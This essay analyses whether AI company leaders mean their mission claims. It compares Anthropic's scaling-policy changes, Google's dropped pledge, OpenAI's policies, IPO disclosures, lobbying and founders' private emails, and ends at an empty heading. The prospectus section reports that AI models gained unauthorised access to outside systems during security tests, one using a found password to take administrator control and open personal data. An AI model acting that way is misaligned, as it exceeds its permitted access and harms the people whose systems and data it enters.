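Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 2 April, added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix did not cover, which states an intention but sets no trigger for a pause. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by giving the Trust the power to demand an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

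Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) narrowed the definition of "highly capable". Under version 3.1, if AI tools kept progress at its earlier pace when it would otherwise have halved, that could have counted as doubling the rate of progress. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect AI rapidly improving itself, which a steady overall pace gave little reason to expect. But the definition also determines when external review becomes compulsory and when the promises about competitors apply, so narrowing it may postpone both. In the same version, Anthropic reduced the group of employees guaranteed a fully unredacted Risk Report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material.

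### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was the race argument. It said that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In comments to TIME quoted by Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

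In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet some of the higher safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND considered the strongest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made the higher levels easy to meet by defining them differently, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

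It also claimed successes for the old policy, saying that the ASL-3 deadline had pushed staff to build better filters against misuse and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also argued that the old policy put staff under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have forced Anthropic to pause, possibly for years. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He expected Risk Reports to be more candid because a bad finding would no longer stop the company automatically.

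### The critics and the Centre for the Governance of AI

The fullest outside assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) writing in their own names. They reacted badly at first because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that publishes a worrying report and carries on may avoid the public scrutiny, and perhaps the attention from regulators, that breaking a promise to pause would attract. They also feared that the other companies with similar frameworks, 11 by their count, would follow Anthropic in dropping the pause without adopting its new reports.

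They criticized how Anthropic had presented the old promise. Many people believed it was binding, and the company did not correct them. Karnofsky concedes this, writing that "Anthropic is responsible for that" impression. One commenter on his post had expected the commitments to weaken and was more troubled by an apparent refusal to take responsibility for the lack of regulation. Williams and Freund make the related point that a company that thinks only regulation can solve the problem should campaign for it harder than Anthropic had.

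Their view became more favourable as they studied the details. They accepted that the competitive problem was real, and they preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why, rather than keep it and fall behind or keep it and use the escape clause. The escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that it contributed little to the risk. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, the original promise did little to protect the public, so dropping it made little difference to safety.

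### Applying the tests to Anthropic

Anthropic's main reason for changing its promise was foreseeable. Its 2023 policy had considered dangerous rivals and ruled them out as an excuse. Within days of that policy, METR was advising companies to allow some flexibility in case cautious developers slowed down and reckless ones did not. Karnofsky also says that weak regulation was not recent news in February 2026. Anthropic's other reasons are easier to defend. It seems to have underestimated how ambiguous its tests would be, and in 2023 a reasonable person could have hoped for stronger laws. A sincere leader could have made the promise in that more hopeful year. But Karnofsky writes that a voluntary pause across the industry was never a core goal of these policies, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic advertising the pause to the British government. He was not working at Anthropic in 2023,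 so his doubts do not prove what Amodei thought.

The timing also counts against the company, though less than it might. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. Crossing it would have required a written safety case, not a pause. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the more demanding thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then. So Anthropic changed the promise when it could foresee the burden of keeping it, but before it had to bear that burden. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025 and argued that waiting until the last moment would have looked worse. His dates also make it unlikely that the Pentagon's ultimatum, delivered on the day version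 3.0 came out, caused the rewrite.

Anthropic disclosed the changes well, with one exception. It published the new text, a long explanation, a change log and its first Risk Report, and Karnofsky answered hostile questions in detail. But the official announcement explained the restructuring without using the word "pause". Readers had to learn from Karnofsky's personal post or Kaplan's interview that the move away from pausing was the biggest change.

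The replacement burdens Anthropic, but far less than a pause could. Risk Reports take skilled staff away from other work and may embarrass the company, and the Trust's new powers could become inconvenient. California and the European Union expect some of the reporting anyway. Anthropic chose to leave its roadmap's goals non-binding. Williams and Freund suggested easy additions that would have bound the company more tightly, such as minimum staffing for those goals or board approval before it released models above a certain capability.

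Together, the tests give moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders never firmly intended to pause alone. They give much weaker evidence about whether those leaders believe the race argument. Someone who sincerely thinks the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier has a strong reason not to stop while rivals continue, but so does someone who cares only about revenue. Anthropic's promise to pause was always hard to reconcile with its claim that it had to compete, and in 2026 the company dropped the promise while continuing to make the claim.

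### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a set of AI principles. They listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a company blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. They also argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

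Little of that was new. China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Google wrote its pledge during an argument about defence work. Competition with autocracies is a reason to reconsider a ban on weapons, but a poor reason to drop a ban on surveillance that breaks international norms, since democracies accuse autocracies of such surveillance.

By 2025, Google stood to lose more business by keeping its pledge. Rival developers had moved into defence work the year before, and in July Google won a Pentagon contract like Anthropic's. The contract does not show that Google wanted to build weapons, because much military work doesn't involve them and Google had sold cloud services to the Pentagon under the old principles.

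Google disclosed the change less fully than Anthropic did. It put the new principles on its website and described them in the blog post, but did not explain why it dropped each ban. It replaced the list with promises of human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These aims are reasonable, but they don't rule out any particular product, so an outsider would struggle to identify a breach and Google gives up very little by adopting them.

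Google therefore does worse than Anthropic on the disclosure and cost tests, and no better on the other two. Removing the pledge is only weak evidence of what its leaders believe, because they made it under pressure from staff and may never have held the view behind it. Hassabis is a partial exception because in 2018 he also signed a public pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's new principles did not cancel that personal promise, and whether he keeps it will be better evidence of what he believes.

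### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, requires safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

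This clause did not loosen any safeguard on the day it appeared. It resembles the footnote Anthropic had added six months earlier, but OpenAI's trigger is stricter in one respect. OpenAI requires a rival to have released its system, while Anthropic could have acted when a rival was merely close to a threshold.

OpenAI could have foreseen a reckless competitor in December 2023 as easily as in April 2025, so it could have included the clause from the start. The timing is also awkward, because two months before the change, OpenAI had warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would trigger the stricter safeguards. But when it launched ChatGPT agent that July, it treated the model as having reached the high-risk level for biology and switched on the safeguards without using the clause. That is modest evidence that it had not written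 the clause to avoid safeguards it would soon have to apply.

OpenAI announced the clause in advance, which is more honest than making an absolute promise and rewriting it later. But the clause also means that OpenAI is promising less. The conditions could be hard to meet if someone independent judged them, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's system is high-risk, whether its own safeguards are comparable and whether the overall risk has grown. If OpenAI invokes the clause, it will have to say so publicly, and outsiders can then compare its safeguards with the rival's.

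## Comparing what investors, staff, regulators and the public are told

AI executives have to explain the same decisions to people who want different things. Investors want growth, many recruits want a purpose, and officials want to hear that a company is careful, or lately that it is helping their country win. A leader who believes a mission justification can give every audience the same reasons, in more or less detail, while one who uses it for effect can pick whichever reason each audience will like. Comparing what a leader tells each audience can therefore provide some evidence of belief, even when nobody has sacrificed anything.

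### How to make the comparison

The comparison works only if the subject stays the same. An observer picks one claim, such as how dangerous AI is, and collects what the same company told different groups about it at about the same time. If the statements are years apart, the speaker may have changed their mind. The observer then notes what each audience rewards and what consequences the speaker would face for misleading it.

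Leaders normally word things differently for different audiences, so an observer has to separate a change of emphasis from a contradiction. One way is to ask whether the leader could make both statements to both audiences together. A chief executive who tells doctors that AI may cure diseases, and tells generals that it may help someone build a weapon, could say both things to both groups. This change of emphasis barely changes the odds that the executive is sincere, because honest people also talk to doctors about medicine. But if the executive tells one group that a model is safe to release and the other that it is too dangerous to release, the statements contradict each other and one group has been told something false.

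The most informative statements are those the audience didn't want to hear and no law required. A pretender has little reason to make them.

### Anthropic's prospectus and its public warnings

In its S-1 of 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum used 50,400 words, though it makes quantum computers, which few people see as a threat to civilisation. The length of the section therefore reflects legal caution more than fear.

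Anthropic's people have been blunter elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over the danger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that he put the chance above 10% within the decade. He also said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he thought the risk from current models was low.

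Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the prospectus much tamer. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and downplays both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

The marketing was even more optimistic. In a video for investors, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He added that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business. The video has eleven chapters on Anthropic's investor website, including one on "Frontier and safety research" and three named after corporate customers.

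Most of this passes the same-room test. "Could" is compatible with "10% to 25%", and Amodei had written a long public essay about AI's benefits well before he had shares to sell. He is also cautious when he writes for the public. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* makes a similar complaint about the public essay it discusses. He summarises that essay's message as taking the danger seriously but not speaking "too plainly" or asking for anything too demanding.

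The prospectus and Hubinger's account differ in ways that are harder to dismiss. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Hubinger said this gap already exists, because the company is working towards superintelligence and has no plan for controlling it. An investor who read only the prospectus would think the problem was more hypothetical than the scientist responsible for working on it does.

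The accounts also differ on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making such AI the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to rivals if it fails. Hubinger said his worry comes from future systems of this kind. Both can be right, and together they make up the race argument, but investors heard mainly about the need to build such systems.

### Why a prospectus contains both candour and boilerplate

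Under US securities law, a false statement in a prospectus carries more legal risk than one in an essay or an interview. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly.

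This creates a strong incentive to mention every risk. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Suppose its lawyers see a 0.1% chance of an accident that would halve the value of those shares, and expect buyers to win full compensation if nobody warned them. The expected cost of leaving the warning out is about $41 million, while adding it costs almost nothing. The lawyers would therefore include it whether management thought the chance was 0.1% or 25%, so the existential warning is almost no evidence of what Amodei believes (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

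The incentive also weakens for the most extreme risks, because shareholders can sue after a serious accident but not after human extinction. State of AI similarly argues that disclosure law assumes the worst outcome is financial, and it correctly predicted that Anthropic would describe much of the danger as legal and reputational risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that harms appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing even lists the company's public statements about AI's dangers as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation".

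The law is better at policing statements about specific facts. Courts have treated companies as misleading investors when they describe a problem as only possible after it has already happened, which gives companies a reason to report actual incidents. Anthropic disclosed in the S-1 that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or evading oversight.

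A week later, Anthropic amended the filing to warn that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would bring extra safety rules into force (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This was unwelcome news to give investors two weeks before pricing the shares, and much more useful to outsiders than another paragraph about catastrophe. But it is only weak evidence of sincerity, because omitting it would have been legally dangerous. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a further admission that Anthropic may not notice such an acceleration "until after it has occurred".

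Statements about the mission are legally safer than statements about incidents, because courts usually regard vague aspirations as puffery that no reasonable investor relies on. ABC News notes that Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus and that the words were not legally binding. A partial exception comes from *Omnicare* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court held that a stated opinion can count as a false statement if the speaker doesn't hold it. So if Anthropic's directors told investors that they believed something specific and their internal messages showed that they didn't, a court might examine their sincerity.

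### What OpenAI has told investors

OpenAI used to give investors a much starker warning than Anthropic does. Before its 2025 restructuring, it advised them in a public notice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The same notice put the company's duty to its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors put in billions, so few can have taken the advice about donations literally. The warning also protected OpenAI from disappointed backers, so a cynical company could have used it too.

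OpenAI's current account of its risks is still secret. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company, then valued at $852 billion, had privately submitted its listing documents to the regulator. Altman published a long post arguing that AI should be widely distributed and not left to a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). In September OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was prioritizing safety.

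That explanation may be true, but a company can also postpone a listing because of its finances or a rival's offering, and outsiders can't yet compare the explanation with what OpenAI told the regulator. If the listing goes ahead, they will be able to, because companies that file confidentially must publish the documents at least 15 days before they start marketing the shares. Outsiders could then look for passages on safety spending and on what OpenAI would do if the Foundation halted a release.

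### Licences, Europe and "disastrous" approvals

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency to grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI models. Eight days later in London, he told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat within two days and said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

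In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had also lobbied European officials in private. In a paper sent in September 2022, the company argued that GPT-3, one of its early language models, was "not a high-risk system" in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It wanted to keep general-purpose models out of the EU AI Act's strictest category, and the draft the European Parliament approved left them out. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

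These positions are compatible, since someone can want licences for very powerful future models and still think GPT-3 needs no special rules. The paper also predates the Senate hearing by eight months, so it can't show that Altman was privately undermining what he had just said. But an American licensing agency was hypothetical and might have kept smaller rivals out, while the European rules were close to becoming law and would have applied to OpenAI's existing business. An insincere leader would support the distant rule and resist the near one, but this is also common among sincere people who dislike a badly drafted law.

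Altman's testimony of 8 May 2025 is harder to reconcile with his earlier position. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and he still favoured some regulation. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and he did not defend the one he had proposed.

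Altman spoke to senators at both hearings, but they wanted different things. In 2023, many were alarmed by ChatGPT and wanted rules. By 2025, the committee's chairman wanted to beat China and saw regulation as an obstacle. China had become a stronger competitor in the meantime, as OpenAI could point out. But if Altman had reached his view by weighing the risks, his models' growing power should have given him reasons for licensing as well as against it. His position moved in the same direction as his questioners'. Lying to Congress about a fact is a crime, but nobody can prosecute a witness for an opinion about policy, so both statements are weak evidence of what he believed.

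By June 2026, the political mood had shifted again, and OpenAI (2026) was listing "frontier model safety, security, and accountability" first among its priorities in a published policy agenda.

### Two Californian bills

Anthropic faced a similar test over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and let the state sue them. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes that actually happened but have less power to enforce safety rules before any harm, and it opposed creating a new state agency. Legislators accepted many of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain and did not formally endorse it.

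OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would drive talent out of California and that safety rules should come from Washington. Nine months later, in Washington, Altman said that requiring government approval before AI releases would be disastrous. State and federal officials could each reasonably have concluded that OpenAI wanted light regulation from the other.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The following month, Anthropic publicly urged governments to regulate AI within 18 months. It had been more enthusiastic about regulation in general than about the bill that had nearly become law. Still, its lukewarm letter helped the bill when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which is mild evidence of sincerity.

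In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed the successor, SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic said it was already doing this, so it gave up little by supporting the law. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture the regulators. SB 53 is weak evidence for that accusation, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so it gives Anthropic little protection from small competitors.

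### Political money

Donations show which laws a donor wants when nobody is asking questions, and they cost more than testimony. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state-level AI rules in favour of a single national framework, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, and Brockman gave another $25 million to a group supporting Trump. OpenAI said the donations were personal, but Brockman himself told Wired that they served the mission of making AI benefit humanity.

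Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates from both parties who want safeguards on AI. The gift wasn't a real sacrifice for Anthropic, because it was less than 0.1% of the $30 billion the company had just raised from investors. Brockman's two donations weren't a real sacrifice for him either, since they were less than 0.2% of his stake in OpenAI.

Where the money went is more useful evidence than how much was given. Anthropic gave to the cause it supports in public less than two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum, when it had good reason not to annoy the administration further. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's safety priorities, because one of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Brockman may believe that state laws would slow American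 AI without making it safer. His donations are evidence more about him than about OpenAI, and they suggest that he worries less about weak regulation than the company's policy papers imply.

### What OpenAI told the tax authorities

As a nonprofit, OpenAI has to describe its mission every year on a public tax return, which an officer signs under penalty of perjury. The wording of the mission has changed several times.

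| Tax year | What changed in the stated mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for profit, to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | The promise to share plans and capabilities openly disappears |
| 2021 | OpenAI now develops and deploys safe AI itself, instead of helping the world build it |
| 2022 | The mission becomes to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", still free of any need for profit |
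| 2024 | The mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety or profit |

Critics noticed in early 2026 that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the one-line mission description in its 2024 tax return. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI has used almost the same short sentence as its public mission since its 2018 Charter. The return now matches what OpenAI had already told everyone else. The company also filed it in November 2025, weeks after promising the attorneys general of California and Delaware, in an agreement that officials can enforce, that directors would consider only the mission on safety questions.

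Counting words would also be unfair to OpenAI. Anthropic is not a nonprofit, so it files no equivalent return, as Willison points out. The legal purpose in Anthropic's S-1 refers to "responsible" development and doesn't contain the word "safe" either.

The deleted phrase about profit is more revealing. OpenAI's nonprofit could hardly keep swearing that it was unconstrained by a need for financial returns when its main asset was a company raising tens of billions from investors. Removing the phrase made the form more accurate, and it shows when OpenAI stopped making a claim that had helped it recruit researchers and attract donors in its first years.

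Another statement on OpenAI's tax returns was untrue for a while. The company had said for years that the public could see its governing documents and conflict-of-interest policy on request. Wired reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had refused its request for them and said its practice since 2022 had been not to distribute such documents. This contradicted what the returns told the public, so it fails the same-room test outright. The stakes were small, and carelessness is a likely explanation.

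### Amodei's message about Gulf money

In July 2025 Wired published a Slack message that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff. He told them that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that he was "not thrilled" about the decision. He argued that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.

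Amodei's public position had sounded different. In a 2024 essay he argued that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, and CNBC reported that year that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares. In the message, he tried to reconcile the two positions. He said he opposed giving authoritarian governments control over the AI supply chain, including chips and large data centres. A purely financial stake, he argued, would give them profits but no such control. He conceded that investors might gain influence anyway, because a company that hopes for more of their money later has a reason to please them. He also expected outsiders to call Anthropic hypocritical.

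The distinction is coherent, so this was not a flat contradiction. But the public had heard the principle for years, while staff were also told what the company would give up by keeping it. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, helped lead the next one in February 2026. Anthropic named both investors in its announcements without repeating Amodei's misgivings.

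The message is fairly good evidence that Amodei believes the race argument. He made the argument to people who knew the business, many of whom would dislike the conclusion, and he raised the objections to it himself. The message is weaker evidence than a diary would be, because he was writing to a large staff and had to expect a leak. Employees who joined Anthropic for its mission are also the people who would respect an agonised explanation.

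Later events strengthen the evidence that Amodei meant what he told staff. He wrote that a company could consistently argue that nobody should do something and then reluctantly do it once everyone else did. Seven months later, Anthropic used much the same reasoning to drop its promise to pause alone. A message written only to calm staff would have been a poor guide to such a big decision. But the passage shows how little his belief restrains him when rivals are less scrupulous, and a belief in the need to compete that came from motivated reasoning would produce the same evidence.

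The Pentagon dispute produced two more internal messages. In March 2026 The Information published one in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and complained that the administration disliked Anthropic for not praising Trump. He apologised for the tone. His position on surveillance and autonomous weapons matched his polite public statement, which supports the view that the refusal was more than a performance.

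Altman first conceded in a message to staff that OpenAI's deal looked bad, then reposted the message publicly. CNBC reported that he also told employees that week that OpenAI did not get to make operational decisions about the military's use of its models. The company's announcement had emphasized the limits it had secured. The two accounts differ in emphasis but are consistent, since a contract can rule out two uses and leave every other decision to the military. Still, staff who were worried about the deal heard the less reassuring account.

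### One claim before four audiences

Anthropic's most important mission justification is that the company has to work at the frontier. The table shows how Anthropic or Amodei has presented it to each audience.

| Audience | Version of the claim | What the audience rewards | Penalty for misleading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, March 2023 | Some safety research is possible only on frontier models | Responsibility | Embarrassment |
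| White House, March 2025 | America must keep its lead, with tighter chip controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI | National advantage | Prosecution for false facts, none for opinions |
| Staff, July 2025 | Without Gulf money, staying at the frontier is much harder | Purpose and frankness | Resignations and leaks |
| Investors, October 2026 | Success depends largely on developing the best frontier models | Growth | Lawsuits for losses |

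Amodei could defend all four statements to the same audience. They share a conclusion, but the reason changes, and each audience hears the one it is most likely to accept. A leader might show this pattern because he sincerely holds several good reasons or because he settled on the conclusion first. The statements also span more than three years, during which Anthropic grew from a small laboratory into one of the world's most valuable companies.

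But these reasons justify different amounts of competition. Safety researchers need access to models about as capable as the best in existence, but they don't need their employer to sell the best one. A company slightly behind the leader could probably do most of the same research. Investors are paying for more than a close follower. Suppose Anthropic had a clear lead. It could slow down if its real reason for competing were the one it gives the public, but it would have a reason to extend the lead if its real reason were the one in the prospectus.

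## Private papers, sworn testimony and resignations

The statements compared so far were all meant to persuade an audience. A diary usually isn't, so doubts or worries about the mission in a leader's diary are better evidence of what the leader believes than a speech is. Lawsuits sometimes make such private papers public. Most of the AI company papers released this way are from OpenAI, because Elon Musk sued it. No lawsuit has made the Anthropic founders' diaries public, so the lack of embarrassing entries from them is not evidence in their favour.

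Private papers can also mislead. An opponent in court quotes the most damaging lines, and a diarist may write down a thought and later reject it. Emails between founders are less private than they look, because founders need one another's money, work and votes. Mowshowitz summarises the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Sam Altman as reporting that Altman won Musk's support for OpenAI by arguing that Google should not be the one to build powerful AI. Altman may have believed this, but he was also asking for money.

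An oath adds a penalty for lying, but in court, as before Congress, it deters lies about facts better than lies about motives. If a witness swears that the mission came first, a prosecutor would struggle to prove otherwise.

### The negotiations of 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computing power they needed. Their emails, which OpenAI (2024) published in response to Musk's lawsuit, include an early private version of the race argument. In July, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and wrote, "Maybe another reason to change course." Greg Brockman agreed the same day and proposed starting a for-profit company in 2018, followed at some point by a government project. So the founders did not invent the argument later for the public. But Musk's word "another" suggests that they already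 wanted to change course and were adding to their reasons.

Musk then asked for 50% to 60% of the new company, the chief executive post and "initial control", which he said would "change quickly" as the board grew. In September he had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose. OpenAI says he also told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

On 20 September, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", when OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They told Altman that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also criticised themselves for letting "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, which they said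 was why they had not objected to Musk's control sooner.

This email is more revealing than anything the founders said about the mission in public. Two of them admitted that the prospect of money had led them to ignore the danger OpenAI was supposed to prevent, and they raised that danger at the risk of losing their largest donor. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

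The email is moderate evidence that Brockman and Sutskever believed in the mission in 2017, because someone who only wanted to get rich would have had good reason to keep quiet and take the shares. It isn't stronger evidence because few people would want Musk to have complete control over their work, whatever they thought about AGI, and because the email was also an attempt to win an argument. The email also shows how easily money could distract them from the mission.

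Altman replied to the group that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". But according to Brockman's notes of a meeting on 6 November, Altman said he cared most about "optimum output" and was much more interested in keeping Brockman and Sutskever motivated than in keeping Musk involved. If Brockman and Sutskever would be unhappy in a nonprofit, he said, "let's figure out the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. The two statements are compatible if he only mildly preferred the nonprofit. They suggest that he saw OpenAI's legal form as a means of getting results, a view that someone who believed in the mission could also hold.

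### Brockman's journal

In August 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about it at the trial in May 2026. According to Local News Matters, Brockman explained that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo pointed out that Brockman's stake was now worth nearly $30 billion and asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Brockman conceded that he had not, but argued that the nonprofit's own stake, worth as much as $200 billion, was an extraordinary success for the mission.

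Brockman also testified that the mission was his first priority. The journal entry shows that he wanted to be very rich, but many sincere founders would have thought the same during a negotiation over shares. To learn whether the money or the mission mattered more to him, an observer needs a case where the two conflicted. The "Honest Thoughts" email describes one, in which money took priority for several weeks before the mission did.

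The entries from November 2017 read differently depending on who quotes them. Musk's lawyers used a passage in which Brockman wrote that he and his colleagues "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* shortened this to a claim that Brockman had called the nonprofit mission "a lie". But he had written that they should avoid making a promise because it might turn out to be a lie.

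OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes a longer extract and the company's own account. Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by accepting new terms, including two more board seats for him. They thought it would be deceptive to accept and then create a for-profit company without his approval, so they never accepted. OpenAI says the two had told Musk and his staff that they preferred a for-profit company, and that nobody lied to him.

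The longer extract does not clear Brockman completely. In it he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out" and predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him. In September, Shivon Zilis, the go-between for Musk and OpenAI, had told Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. The judge cited the contrast between this and Brockman's later note when she sent the case to trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). OpenAI is a party to the dispute and chose which passages to publish.

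These entries are evidence of how candid Brockman was with a donor. They are weaker evidence of whether he believed that OpenAI had to build AGI for everyone's benefit, because he could have believed that and still thought a nonprofit was too poor to do it.

In a January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety and "be perceived" as providing a public good. He also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." The email is hard to classify because Brockman treated the mission as both a cause and a competitive advantage. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary the following year.

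### What the verdict decided

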